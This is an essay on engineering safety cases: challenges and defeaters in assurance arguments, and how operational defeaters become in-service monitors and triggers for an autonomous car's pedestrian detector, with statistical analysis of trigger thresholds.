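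The notation reuses two of the existing symbols and adds a link and a cross:

| Part | How engineers draw it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-goal | A goal at the start of a challenge link | A claim that puts its target in doubt |
| Counter-solution | A solution at the start of a challenge link | Evidence against its target |
| Challenge link | A dashed line with an open arrowhead | Which part of the argument is under attack |
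| Defeated | A cross over a symbol or link | That the symbol or link is no longer valid |

A challenge can point to any element or link, including another challenge. Like an ordinary goal, a counter-goal needs its own supporting argument and evidence before the challenge is complete.

Engineers have to choose carefully which part of the argument to challenge. If the camera changes, for example, the old test results are still an accurate record, so the challenge belongs on the claim that the test platform represents the real vehicle. SCSC warns that if engineers challenge valid evidence when the problem is how the argument uses it, the effect on the rest of the argument becomes unclear.

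A similar difficulty arises when several goals jointly support another. A reviewer may accept all three claims about the car's testing and still think that together they do not demonstrate SR1. In GSN, the links from those claims count as a single inference, so the reviewer cannot challenge just one of them. SCSC solves this by inserting a strategy, such as "argument by testing", which the reviewer can challenge instead.

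*Assurance Case Guidance* contains a short example in which challenges are themselves defeated. The main argument claims that engineers have identified all the threats to a system. It relies on a structured brainstorm, in which a list of keywords guided the discussion, and on a register where the engineers recorded every threat. SCSC then adds two challenges:

- A counter-goal claims that a structured brainstorm is not a good approach. A second counter-goal replies that standards recommend structured brainstorms for analysing threats, and cites the relevant clauses. This defeats the challenge.
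- A counter-solution presents a threat that is missing from the register. A counter-goal replies that the threat is not realistic in the system's operating environment, and cites a description of that environment. This also defeats the challenge.

The original argument survives both challenges, but one reply is less likely to last than the other. The reply about brainstorms will hold unless the standards change, whereas the reply about the missing threat depends on where the system operates. If the owner moves the system, the threat may become realistic, and the challenge will be valid again. SCSC doesn't discuss this possibility, but an engineer could notice it from the diagram, which records both the challenge and the evidence used to reject it. A conventional argument would show only the brainstorm and the register.

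If a challenge succeeds, engineers have to judge which other parts of the argument it affects, as in Kelly and McDermid's method. In one of SCSC's examples, separate goals about the product, the development process and experience in the field all support a higher goal. Losing the field evidence weakens the higher goal, but the other two goals may still be enough to keep it valid. In practice, SCSC expects engineers to rewrite the argument after a strong challenge more often than they mark the defeat at every level above it.

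The standard's guidance uses "rebut" for a challenge by a counter-goal and "undercut" for a challenge by a counter-solution, though SCSC admits that the standard uses the terms differently elsewhere. By the guidance's definition, a fleet record with too many missed pedestrians would undercut SR1, but in Pollock's sense it rebuts SR1. Pollock's distinction is more helpful to an operator, who needs to know whether the car is failing its requirement or there is just no longer evidence that the car meets it.

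### What a dialectic case adds

Engineers have always questioned their own arguments as they wrote them, but a dialectic case keeps a record of the questioning. The record shows what each challenge attacks, what supports it, what the answer was, and whether the challenge still stands. Reviewers can see which objections the developers considered, and later engineers can check whether the answers still hold. The record gives no new reason to believe that the car is safe unless answering the challenges produced new evidence.

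It is hard to say whether this makes systems safer. SCSC described the practice as relatively immature in 2021 and found few public examples of real use. Its guidance cites one study of two randomly chosen accidents involving new technology. The study concluded that challenging the safety arguments could have revealed at least some of the weaknesses in time, including a failure to allow for changes in the operating environment. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because anyone who looks for defeaters after an accident has a good idea of where to look.

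Bias can also affect the choice of challenges. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. A team that believes in its system may write down weak objections and defeat them all. SCSC accepts that people find it hard to criticise their own thinking, and suggests bringing in somebody else. For the Nimrod, this could have meant asking the people who maintained it, which the diagram notation alone would not have ensured.

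There is also the question of when to stop looking. One proposal that SCSC reports is to apply a fixed set of guidewords, which are prompts for possible objections, to every part of the argument. This gives the search a definite end, but the claim to have done enough is only as good as the list of guidewords. (Researchers have since tried using language models to suggest defeaters.)

### Where the schools disagree

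None of these approaches requires engineers to eliminate every defeater, but they treat the remaining ones differently. In eliminative argumentation, each remaining defeater is a doubt that lowers confidence. Assurance 2.0 is stricter and considers a case finished only when engineers have refuted each defeater, changed the case to overcome it, or justified it as a residual risk. SCSC allows defeaters in a completed argument and says they may represent accepted residual doubts, but it sets no test for accepting them.

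Assurance 2.0 has the best rule for deciding whether to deploy. It requires somebody to take responsibility for each remaining doubt, and it doesn't let many trivial successes make up for one serious failure. Its weakness is that "tolerable" and "credible" are matters of judgement, so a biased team can still reach the conclusion it wants. Outsiders can at least challenge the team's written justification.

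People also disagree about who should see the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar, a colleague of theirs, who says "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, the evaluator should receive a finished argument and judge it independently. Some evaluators, though, want to know which objections the developers considered, partly to see whether their own doubts are among them. The software for Assurance 2.0 can hide or show the defeaters, which suits both groups. SCSC similarly suggests keeping the challenges in a separate side-argument so they don't clutter the main one.

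The sharpest disagreement concerns numbers. Goodenough and colleagues tie confidence to the elimination of doubts, which leads naturally to a count. SCSC's dialectic notation has no figure for confidence at all. Bloomfield and colleagues do calculate probabilities, normally by adding up doubts:

doubt = 1 − confidence

doubt in a claim = sum of the doubts in the claims that support it

One rule adds up the doubts in the supporting claims to get the doubt in the conclusion. If engineers have 99% confidence in each of ten claims, the doubt in the conclusion is 10 × 1% = 10%, which leaves 90% confidence. The rule is cautious because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances. It can be much too cautious for a large argument. With a hundred claims at 99%, it gives no confidence at all, whereas confidence would be about 37% if the doubts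 were independent. Engineers can therefore adjust the results by hand, but that brings back the judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the figure to see which parts of the argument need more work and to match the amount of evidence to the level of risk, not to decide whether a case is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise treat probability as only one of four ways to assess confidence, alongside logical soundness, dialectical examination and residual risks. This restraint seems right, because people who propose formulas for confidence usually demonstrate them on an example where the answer looks plausible, and rarely test them in controlled experiments. A single percentage also hides which doubt remains and what would show that it has come true, which is the information that matters most for a car already on the road.

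Assurance 2.0 has its own difficulty with systems in service. Bloomfield and colleagues treat defeaters as temporary. Engineers raise them during development or review, resolve them, and then keep them only as commentary. Bloomfield and colleagues also call an argument indefeasibly sound only if no credible new information would change the judgement that it is sound. But new cameras and routes are credible, and a developer can expect both. A defeater such as "the camera is no longer the one in the tests" may become true two years after the car enters service.

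An engineer can deal with this in advance by limiting the claim to cars with the original camera, or by adding a claim that the operator will repeat the tests after any change. Either way, somebody has to find out when the camera changes. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote. They say that when a defeater reveals a flaw in the system, one response is to add a monitor that detects and masks the hazardous condition during operation. They cite Hawkins and Ryan Conmy for a systematic approach along these lines.

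## Finding operational defeaters before deployment, 2023 to 2025

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy begin with a safety argument that its authors consider finished. Engineers then go through it again, one element at a time:

1. They pick an element, which can be a claim, a piece of evidence, an assumption or an item of context.
2. They ask whether any event that could foreseeably happen in service would defeat it.
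3. They write the answer as a challenge claim, which is a statement that would become true if the event happened.
4. They name the counter-evidence that would show it had become true.

The result is an operational dialectic argument, which consists of the original safety argument, its operational defeaters and the counter-evidence for each defeater. Engineers later turn each piece of counter-evidence into something to monitor.

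All these challenges are hypothetical when engineers write them. For example, "Someone has changed the vehicle since deployment" is false on the day the car enters service. There is no counter-evidence for it yet, and engineers deliberately leave the challenge incomplete. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0 they could refute it that day, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy keep it open because a later visit to a workshop could make it true.

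Hawkins and Ryan Conmy seem to have been the first to derive monitors from defeaters. Denney and Pai, in their review of related work, credit the idea to that pair's paper alone. Parts of the idea are older. In 2004 a British defence standard told engineers to challenge a safety case throughout the system's life and to search for counter-evidence. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, quote this passage and list critical questions for ten common types of safety argument. If an argument relies on past data, for example, reviewers should ask whether modifications have made the old experience irrelevant. (The Nimrod had been modified to refuel in flight.) If it relies on testing under operational conditions, they should ask how closely those conditions match real use. Both questions could lead an engineer to an operational defeater, but Yuan and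 Kelly meant them for building and reviewing arguments and did not turn the answers into monitors.

### The object detection argument, element by element

The car's safety argument, in the fragment described earlier, has ten claims, four pieces of evidence and two items of context. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy raise five challenges to it:

| Challenge claim | What it puts in doubt | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
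| Performance observed in operation does not satisfy SR1 | The component, as implemented, addresses SR1 | Measurements of detection performance in service |
| The operating context differs from the one predicted | The test cases are sufficient within the operating context | Observations of where and how the car operates |
| Someone has changed the vehicle since deployment | The test platform represents the real vehicle | Vehicle change reports |
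| Users or engineers have found problems with the software | The design contains no errors that could contribute to hazards | Bug reports |
| Someone has changed the component since deployment | The design and development ensure that the component can meet SR1 | A software update |

**Observed performance.** The top claim is the easiest to challenge because an engineer only has to consider what would happen if it were false, which is that the car would fail to detect too many pedestrians. The engineer doesn't have to predict the cause, since a new camera, heavy snow and a software fault would all raise the rate of missed detections. However, this rate is a lagging indicator, so it rises only after the car has started missing more pedestrians.

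**Operating context.** The engineers who wrote the test cases had to predict what the car would encounter. If the fleet spends more time driving into low sun than they expected, the tests may no longer be sufficient. The car might still cope well, so this is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy word the challenge about vehicle changes very broadly. New tyres count as a change, for example, though they hardly affect whether the test platform is representative for detecting objects. An engineer could narrow the challenge to changes that affect the images the component receives. But the workshop would then have to decide which changes to report, and a mechanic may not realise that a new windscreen can alter the images from a camera behind it. The broad wording produces more reports to check, but it leaves the decision to somebody who knows the safety case.

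The design review found no hazardous errors. A bug report could show that the reviewers missed one, or it could describe a harmless fault, such as one in how the software stores its logs.

The claims about development concern the software that the engineers originally built and reviewed, but after a software update the car runs a different version. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy explain this as a challenge to the development claim, but it also affects the testing claims, because the test results describe the old version. An engineer who followed only the link to the development claim could review the new code carefully and forget to repeat the tests.

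The tyres and the harmless bug show that a challenge claim can be true without defeating anything. When introducing their method, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy write that elements become defeated once the counter-evidence exists, but later they write only that an element "may be defeated". The weaker version is right. Herd and Heinemann also point out that a qualitative defeater can only refute its target or leave it unchanged. One bug report and fifty therefore look the same in the diagram, and engineers have to assess how serious they are.

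The fragment's sixteen elements receive only five challenges. Some elements are hard to challenge, such as the claim that the component passed its tests, although somebody might later discover that the results were wrong. Other defeaters, including ones about camera calibration and lidar faults, belong to parts of the safety case outside the fragment. But Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't record whether they examined the remaining elements and found nothing. That hardly matters in a simplified example, but it would in a real project. The main advantage they claim for the method is that it is systematic, and a reviewer can't check this without knowing which of the unchallenged elements were examined.

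### An assumption and an item of context

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy intend the method to cover assumptions and context as well, but none of their five challenges directly targets either. The two defeaters below are invented examples.

Suppose the safety case assumes that depot staff clean the camera lens before each day's driving. An engineer asks what could make this false and thinks of an understaffed depot that cleans the lenses only every third day. The challenge claim is "cars are entering service with dirty lenses". The obvious counter-evidence is a gap in the cleaning log, but staff who skip the cleaning may still tick the box, so the engineer adds blur in the day's first images. Naming the counter-evidence makes the engineer consider whether anybody would notice that the lenses were dirty.

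Now suppose the definition of the operating context includes only roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less. The city raises the limit on one street to 60 km/h, and the car follows the new limit. The challenge claim is "the car's routes include roads outside the definition", and the counter-evidence is a notice from the road authority. A check on the camera images would not reveal the change because the street looks the same. The change matters because a faster car must detect people from further away. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 40 metres from 60 km/h, so tests of detection at 30 metres would no longer be enough. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, the challenge could also affect every other claim that depends on the definition.

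### Challenging every level of the argument

The design is usually finished by the time the safety argument is. If a defeater then shows that a car needs a second sensor, adding one may be very expensive. Leveson criticized safety cases partly for this "after-the-fact assurance", in which engineers start arguing for safety when they can no longer change much of the design.

Hawkins's method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* moves the questioning to an earlier stage. Developers normally build a GSN argument in cycles. They state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy, write supporting claims, and repeat this for each new claim until they reach evidence. After each cycle, Hawkins has them look for challenges to what they have just written, decide how to respond, and carry out the response before they move down a level. Independent reviewers examine the case at suitable points, and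 monitoring and updating continue for the rest of the system's life.

Developers can respond to a challenge in five ways:

- **Rebut it**, by showing that it is not valid for this system.
- **Change** the system or the argument.
- **Add a confidence argument**, which gives reasons to trust part of the case. For a document, these might include the competence of the people who wrote it.
- **Add an operational argument**, which shows that people are doing what the safety case relies on. For example, a predicted failure rate may hold only if staff maintain the component often enough.
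- **Monitor** for counter-evidence that may or may not appear, such as a component failing in a way that nobody predicted.

Operational defeaters lead mostly to the last two, operational arguments and monitors. An operational argument depends on continuing evidence that things are going well, while a monitor checks for evidence that they are not. A careful developer would want both. For the dirty lens, the operational argument would rely on training and audits at the depot, and the monitor would check for blurred images.

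Hawkins's example is an infusion pump that delivers insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The first version of the argument supports this by addressing each hazard in the hazard log, which lists blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Before going any further, he raises four challenge claims and one piece of counter-evidence:

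| Challenge | Response | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Confidence argument | Argue from the engineers' experience, independent review and document control |
| Someone may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Rebuttal | Cite tests before release which show that nobody can tamper with it |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | Operational argument | Provide a manual and training, and have independent auditors check how staff use it |
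| The hazard log may be incomplete | Confidence argument and operational argument | Justify how they identified hazards, and give users a way to report new ones |
| A report from earlier pumps describes a hazard missing from the log, an allergic reaction to the materials | Change | Add the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument |

The operational arguments cannot be complete at this stage. Developers can write the manual in advance, but the training records and audit reports will not exist until hospitals use the pump.

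The rebuttal is the least convincing response. The developers believe that there is no credible way to modify the pump after it leaves the factory, and their own tests support this. But this is a prediction about what other people will manage to do, and one report of a modified pump would overturn it, so it needs its own operational defeater. Hawkins instead removes the challenge from the main diagram, although he wants the developers to keep a record of it.

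Reporting new hazards is a form of monitoring, but Hawkins makes it part of an operational argument, and none of the five challenges leads to monitoring as a separate response. The categories overlap, which does little harm as long as someone collects the reports.

### Linking the design to what operators do

The people who write these operational claims often rely on others to make them true. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, observe that operators tend to set aside the design safety case. They often manage risk with "bow-tie" diagrams, which show the barriers between a hazard, its causes and its consequences. These diagrams are easier to read, but they may not show operators exactly how a barrier contributes to safety or how reliable it has to be.

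Fenn and colleagues propose an operational claim point (OCP), a label that marks where the design argument depends on something that happens in service. The label refers to a separate argument in the operational safety case. Operators can read that argument without working through the whole design, and can still trace each of their tasks to the claim it supports. Designers have to state what they need from the operator, where they might otherwise have referred vaguely to "standard operating procedures".

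One OCP for the insulin pump belongs to the definition of routine use. In hospitals, the operational argument relies on written procedures and audits. For patients at home, it relies on training and follow-up every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients, and every twelve months for established patients.

Another example is an airliner's emergency chutes. They must deploy when someone opens a door in an emergency, but not when the crew open it after a normal flight, so the crew switch the doors to manual first. Fenn and colleagues attach one OCP to the design of the chute system, because it requires regular maintenance. The operational argument is that the servicing schedule includes this work, an independent inspector approves it, and staff review the maintenance logs before every flight. A second OCP concerns the crew's procedure. The argument there is that crews learn it,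 rehearse it and have a colleague check it.

The evidence for the crew's procedure is a training manual and a training plan. These show that the airline intends crews to switch the doors to manual, but not that crews do so at the end of a late flight. An operational defeater would cover this gap. Its challenge claim could be "crews skip the check when they are in a hurry", and its counter-evidence could be chutes that deploy at the gate. The operator demonstrates an OCP, and a defeater gives it a way to discover that the demonstration was wrong.

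In *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (2025), the same three people try OCPs on a safety case written by others. The case covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator, from damage. A large block absorbs the beam at the end of a run and has to cool before the next experiment. Fenn and colleagues imagine how control of the block's temperature might change over the years, and stress that they are not describing real events at CERN.

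At first the operators wait for a minimum time between experiments. They helped to develop the system and understand why the wait matters, so this works. Later, experiments begin too early more and more often. Fenn and colleagues suggest several possible causes:

- New operators know less about the consequences of not waiting.
- Experienced operators have become complacent because nothing has gone wrong.
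- The original calculation of the cooling time was inaccurate.
- There is commercial pressure to run more experiments.

The owner responds by installing a system that measures the block's temperature and prevents a new experiment until the block is cool enough. In another scenario, some operators use both the waiting time and the automatic system, and have to decide what to do when the two disagree.

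Engineers could have written down all four causes as operational defeaters before the machine started up. Two of them, a wrong calculation and an impatient manager, would have given the engineers a reason to measure the temperature from the beginning, because neither can change a thermometer reading.

Fenn and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the automatic system removes the need for the OCP because operators no longer have to wait. A temperature sensor can drift or fail, so the safety case still depends on people, who now have to maintain the sensor instead of waiting. In the same paper, Fenn and colleagues attach an OCP to the maintenance of another automatic system, which monitors the power supply to the collider's magnets.

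They leave some questions open, including how to handle one design used by several operators and whether a single cause could defeat multiple operational safeguards at once. For instance, an exhausted cabin crew might forget to switch a door to manual and also miss the mistake when they check each other's work.

### Developers as their own critics

Hawkins wants both developers and independent reviewers to challenge the safety case. Asking developers to challenge their own case seems to invite the confirmation bias that the challenges are meant to prevent, but he argues that leaving the job to reviewers makes things worse, because developers then concentrate on the positive case and reviewers discover problems when they are expensive to fix. Independent reviewers can come from elsewhere in the company or from outside it, and are particularly good at spotting unstated assumptions and bringing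 in counter-evidence from other systems.

Yuan and Kelly kept the defending and attacking roles separate, as Kelly had already urged. Their proposal, still a plan in 2011, was to borrow formal rules of dialogue from philosophy that require each side to stand by the statements it has made or accepted. Software would keep the record and might advise the participants on their next move.

Hawkins's combination is sensible, but his examples can't show that it overcomes bias. He and Ryan Conmy wrote both the car's argument and the challenges to it, and he did the same for the pump. Both papers leave trials by independent engineers for later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also say they still have to observe systems in operation to find out whether the resulting monitors are effective.

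Better records would at least show when a search for defeaters was one-sided. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. They derived 16 criteria for good documentation and designed a standard card to meet them. For each defeater, the card records what it is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the engineers dealt with it, including any monitoring. A reviewer could then see, for example, that every challenge to the car's cameras came from the people who chose them. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet studied how other people use them.

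### Too many challenges

A full safety case has far more than the car's sixteen elements, and an imaginative engineer can think of several challenges to each. Hawkins asks developers to be "reasonable and proportionate" and to look for challenges that could seriously threaten the case. He accepts that they may find none at some levels. Like SCSC, he would keep the challenges out of the main diagram. Gohar and colleagues want a written reason for every defeater, with an estimate of its likelihood and severity, partly to discourage frivolous ones.

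Hiding the challenges makes the diagram easier to read, but engineers still have to decide which parts of the argument to challenge. When Ratiu and colleagues applied Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method to an argument about safety performance indicators (SPIs), they wrote eleven challenge claims, concentrating on the parts they considered most uncertain. They did not challenge the claim that the system for collecting SPI data is dependable, because they thought this was easier to achieve.

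Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, turn the same idea into a calculation. Experts give each of the lowest claims two scores between 0 and 1. The decision score runs from rejecting the claim to accepting it, and the confidence score reflects how much information the expert has. From these they calculate:

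belief = decision + (confidence − 1) / 2

disbelief = (confidence + 1) / 2 − decision

uncertainty = 1 − belief − disbelief

Engineers challenge any claim whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Laxman and colleagues demonstrate this on a function that steers a car through roadworks, with a threshold of 0.2. Three of the five lowest-level claims exceed it. The most uncertain, at 0.6, is that engineers have properly defined the variables that control steering and speed. Laxman and colleagues examine the doubtful claims with eliminative argumentation, which they consider more flexible than Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, though they do not compare the two in practice. They define four SPIs for doubts that only data from the road can settle.

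Belief and disbelief always add up to the confidence score, so for these claims uncertainty is 1 minus confidence. The decision score doesn't affect which of these claims engineers challenge, so in effect they challenge the ones the experts feel they know least about.

Confidence scores are a poor way to find operational defeaters. The people who trusted the Nimrod would have given it a high score. Even when experts are right to be confident in a claim at deployment, it may stop being true later. It would be better to start with the claims that are most likely to become false in service and that support the most other claims.

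### Defeaters nobody imagines

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask engineers about events that could foreseeably occur, so their method can't be expected to find unforeseeable ones. Yuan and Kelly describe an accident involving one. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Because braking in the air would be dangerous, a safety feature kept the braking system off until both wheels were on the ground. The crosswind had tilted the aircraft, so it landed on one wheel. The brakes did not work for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and began to burn. Yuan and Kelly attribute the accident to an undiscovered hazard. One of their critical questions is whether the list of hazards is complete. That was the right question to ask about this aircraft, but asking it doesn't identify the missing hazard.

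Hazards missing from a team's hazard log are sometimes already listed in work on similar products. In Hawkins's example, the developers of a pump learn about allergic reactions from a report on earlier pumps. Yuan and Kelly had used an insulin pump as an example fourteen years before, with eight hazards from a software engineering textbook, including allergic reactions and electrical interference with other medical equipment. Hawkins's hazard log omits the interference even after the update. His pump is a deliberately simple illustration, but a real team could make the same omission and correct it in an afternoon by reading about similar products.

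For truly new events, engineers can place broad defeaters near the top of the argument. The defeater "Performance observed in operation does not satisfy SR1" covers causes that nobody has thought of, if they make the car fail to detect pedestrians more often. Ratiu and colleagues add meta-SPIs, which check whether the ordinary SPIs are working. One detects an actual loss, such as a crash, that occurred without violating any SPI lower in the safety case. Such a loss means that the engineers overlooked something, and they can start looking for the missing defeater.

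Such a check finds the gap only after the loss. Another meta-SPI can warn earlier, because it detects a violation high in the argument when there are none below it, and a high-level claim can fail before anyone is hurt. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also expect operators to review the safety case periodically and add monitors, and Hawkins wants them to collect information from component suppliers and similar systems. A manufacturer could then learn about a new defeater from another company's near miss, if that company is willing to share it.

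## From defeater to monitor and trigger

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, engineers first identify the counter-evidence for each defeater. They then decide what to monitor, what criterion to use to judge the information, and what trigger to set. The trigger is the point at which they treat the information as counter-evidence and begin an impact assessment.

For a camera that may have gone out of calibration, the monitor is a check of the maintenance records, the criterion is the time since the last calibration, and the trigger is six months. A monitor can be any means of learning that the counter-evidence exists, so this one doesn't require installing a sensor.

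The complete example has nine pieces of counter-evidence. Five come from the fragment about object detection, and four come from other parts of the car's safety case:

| Group | Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | Detection performance in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate more than 10% above the rate in testing |
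| Context | Observations of where and how the car operates | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images outside the test distribution |
| Changes | Vehicle change reports | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Changes that may affect software performance | Notification of a modification |
| Changes | Software update | Software version | Change to the object detection software | A non-approved version is running |
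| Reports | Software bug reports | Errors discovered in operation | Errors in object detection | Notification of such an error |
| Reports | Incident reports | Reports from the vehicle's operators | Incidents related to object detection | Notification of an incident that may be hazardous |
| Equipment health | Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since last calibration | More than six months |
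| Equipment health | Camera drift measurements | Drift in the camera's images | Rate of drift | Faster than the design assumed |
| Equipment health | Lidar error status | Health of the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance | Availability | No output to the object detection component |

In five of the rows, a single event sets off the trigger. These triggers need no statistics, but their wording matters. For example, an approved software update does not set off the version trigger, even though the old test results don't describe the new version. This is safe only if approving an update requires revising the safety case.

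The other four rows depend on a measurement. Two of them concern the same camera. The maintenance record shows whether a garage has calibrated it on time, and the drift measurement shows whether a six-month interval is short enough.

### Testing the 10% trigger

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy explain only one of their numbers, the 10% for missed pedestrians. In their example, the component did much better in testing than SR1 requires, so a small deviation does not matter. After a 10% rise, the component would still satisfy SR1, but the rise would show that the safety case had predicted performance wrongly. This is a good reason to leave a margin, but it doesn't account for chance, which matters a great deal over 1,000 miles.

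Suppose that the component missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing. If misses occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the number in each 1,000 miles follows a Poisson distribution, which *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists among the most common models for hazardous events on the road. The trigger is 2.2 misses, and a count is always a whole number, so any stretch with three or more misses exceeds it. If nothing has changed since testing, the probability of this is:

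P(3 or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.32

About 32% of 1,000-mile stretches would therefore set off the trigger even if the true rate had not changed. If the true rate had risen by 10%, to 2.2, the figure would be 38%, so the trigger going off is only weak evidence of such a rise. It scores 0.08 on the measure of evidential weight that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, where useless evidence scores 0 and perfect evidence scores 1.

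More miles solve the problem. Let μ be the number of misses that engineers expect over some distance if nothing has changed. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. To limit false alarms to 5%, engineers set the trigger 1.645 standard deviations above μ. To detect a true 10% rise 80% of the time, they need the new mean, 1.1μ, to be 0.84 standard deviations above the trigger:

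1.1μ − 0.84√(1.1μ) = μ + 1.645√μ

0.1√μ = 1.645 + 0.84√1.1 ≈ 2.53

μ ≈ 640

At 2 misses per 1,000 miles, it takes 320,000 miles to reach 640 expected misses. The trigger is then 682 misses, about 6.5% above the expected number. If engineers left the trigger at 10% above the expected number, or 704 misses, a true 10% rise in the miss rate would set it off only about half the time.

A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year would take 27 years to drive about 320,000 miles, whereas a fleet of 100 taxis that each drive 100 miles a day would take 32 days. Detecting a small change therefore requires pooling data across a fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count misses across the fleet, but they should compare the rates over a much longer distance.

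Pooling can also hide a large local change. Suppose that 10 of the 100 taxis work in one city and the miss rate there doubles. The fleet's overall rate rises by only 10%, so engineers may need a month to detect it. If they monitor that city separately, they can detect the doubling after about 10 expected misses, or 5,000 miles, which the 10 taxis drive in five days. But each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

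These figures are optimistic for two further reasons. First, the rate in testing is itself an estimate. If engineers tested the car for 100,000 miles and counted 200 misses, the standard error is about 14 misses, or 7%, so an apparent 10% rise could easily come from a test that happened to record too few misses. Second, misses may cluster, for example on wet evenings, which makes the counts vary more than a plain Poisson model allows. *Closed-Loop Policies* mentions a Poisson-Gamma model, which allows for this extra variation. If the variance is twice the mean, engineers need twice the distance.

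Engineers can also check the data as it arrives instead of waiting for a fixed distance. In the cumulative-sum method, they keep a running total of how far the misses exceed expectations and raise the alarm when the total reaches a limit. A large rise in misses triggers the alarm quickly, and a small one triggers it eventually. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapted the method to counts with seasonal patterns, using data from a call centre. Missed pedestrians could also follow a seasonal pattern, since more people walk in the dark in winter. Herd and Heinemann suggest the simpler precaution of acting only if a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum time or number of observations.

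No method removes the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. Engineers should therefore report both error rates for Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's trigger, along with the distance needed to achieve them, whether they choose the threshold by judgement or derive it from a model of the risk.

### Counting missed pedestrians

All this assumes that somebody can count the missed detections. A car's detection log doesn't include the pedestrians the car failed to detect, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't explain where the count would come from. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, use a similar example and conclude that, while driving, a car cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian. They suggest proxies such as the detector's estimated uncertainty, the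 weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

Engineers can also examine recordings where sensors disagree, such as when the lidar picks up a moving object but the camera software reports nothing there. This will not reveal a pedestrian whom both sensors missed. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a detector with itself. The method alters each image in several ways, runs the detector on every version, and measures how well the boxes it draws around objects overlap. In controlled experiments, the results agreed more than 90% with measures that require correctly labelled images. However, a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every version could still appear consistent.

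Another approach is to train a second, much smaller network to predict the detector's mistakes. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) does this using the detector's internal signals. In tests with two detectors and two driving-image datasets, the network failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images in which the detector had missed a vehicle or a person. But the overall accuracy reported for the combination with the 3% result implies that the network also flagged at least a quarter of the images in which the detector had missed nothing.

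People therefore still have to look at recordings. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes a tiered process in which reviewers examine part of the driving logs and engineers estimate the event rate from the reviewers' findings. This estimate has a margin of error, in addition to the random variation in the misses.

Engineers have to keep the search method the same, whichever one they choose. If they find half of all misses at first and later improve the search to find 60%, the recorded miss rate rises by 20% and sets off the trigger, even though the detector is as good as before.

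The rate in testing has a similar weakness. People label the objects in test images, and if both the labeller and the detector overlook a pedestrian, nobody counts a miss. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that more careful labelling of four well-known image collections reduced the share of objects missing from the labels by 50% to 72%. The largest reduction was in KITTI, a collection of driving images that Keser and Knoll also used. If the review of road data is more careful than the original labelling, the car will seem to have become worse after deployment.

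Engineers also need to define what counts as a miss. If a camera takes ten images a second, a pedestrian in view for five seconds appears in 50 images. The detector can miss that person in one image with little effect, but missing them in all 50 could be fatal. For traffic cones, Herd and Heinemann count a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance in a single image. For pedestrians, it would make more sense to count the people the car detects too late to stop for.

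### Measuring departure from the operating context

The trigger for context is "images outside the test distribution", which is again hard to apply. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and amount of edges, and flagged any image with an extreme value compared with the training images.

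The detector made errors on 20% of the ordinary test images. The check flagged about 20% of the images with errors and 19% of those without, so a flag was practically no evidence that the detector had failed. Adding artificial fog or blur produced these results:

| Images | Detector made an error | Check flagged the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% |
| Moderate blur, as if through frosted glass | 39% | 19% |

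The fog result is poor for an aircraft about to land, because the check would reject a great many images that the detector handles correctly. It is much better for a safety case, because a change of context is an undercutting defeater, so engineers need to know about the fog even if the detector copes with it. The blur is more worrying in both situations because it nearly doubled the detector's errors without affecting the check, and a dirty lens might do the same.

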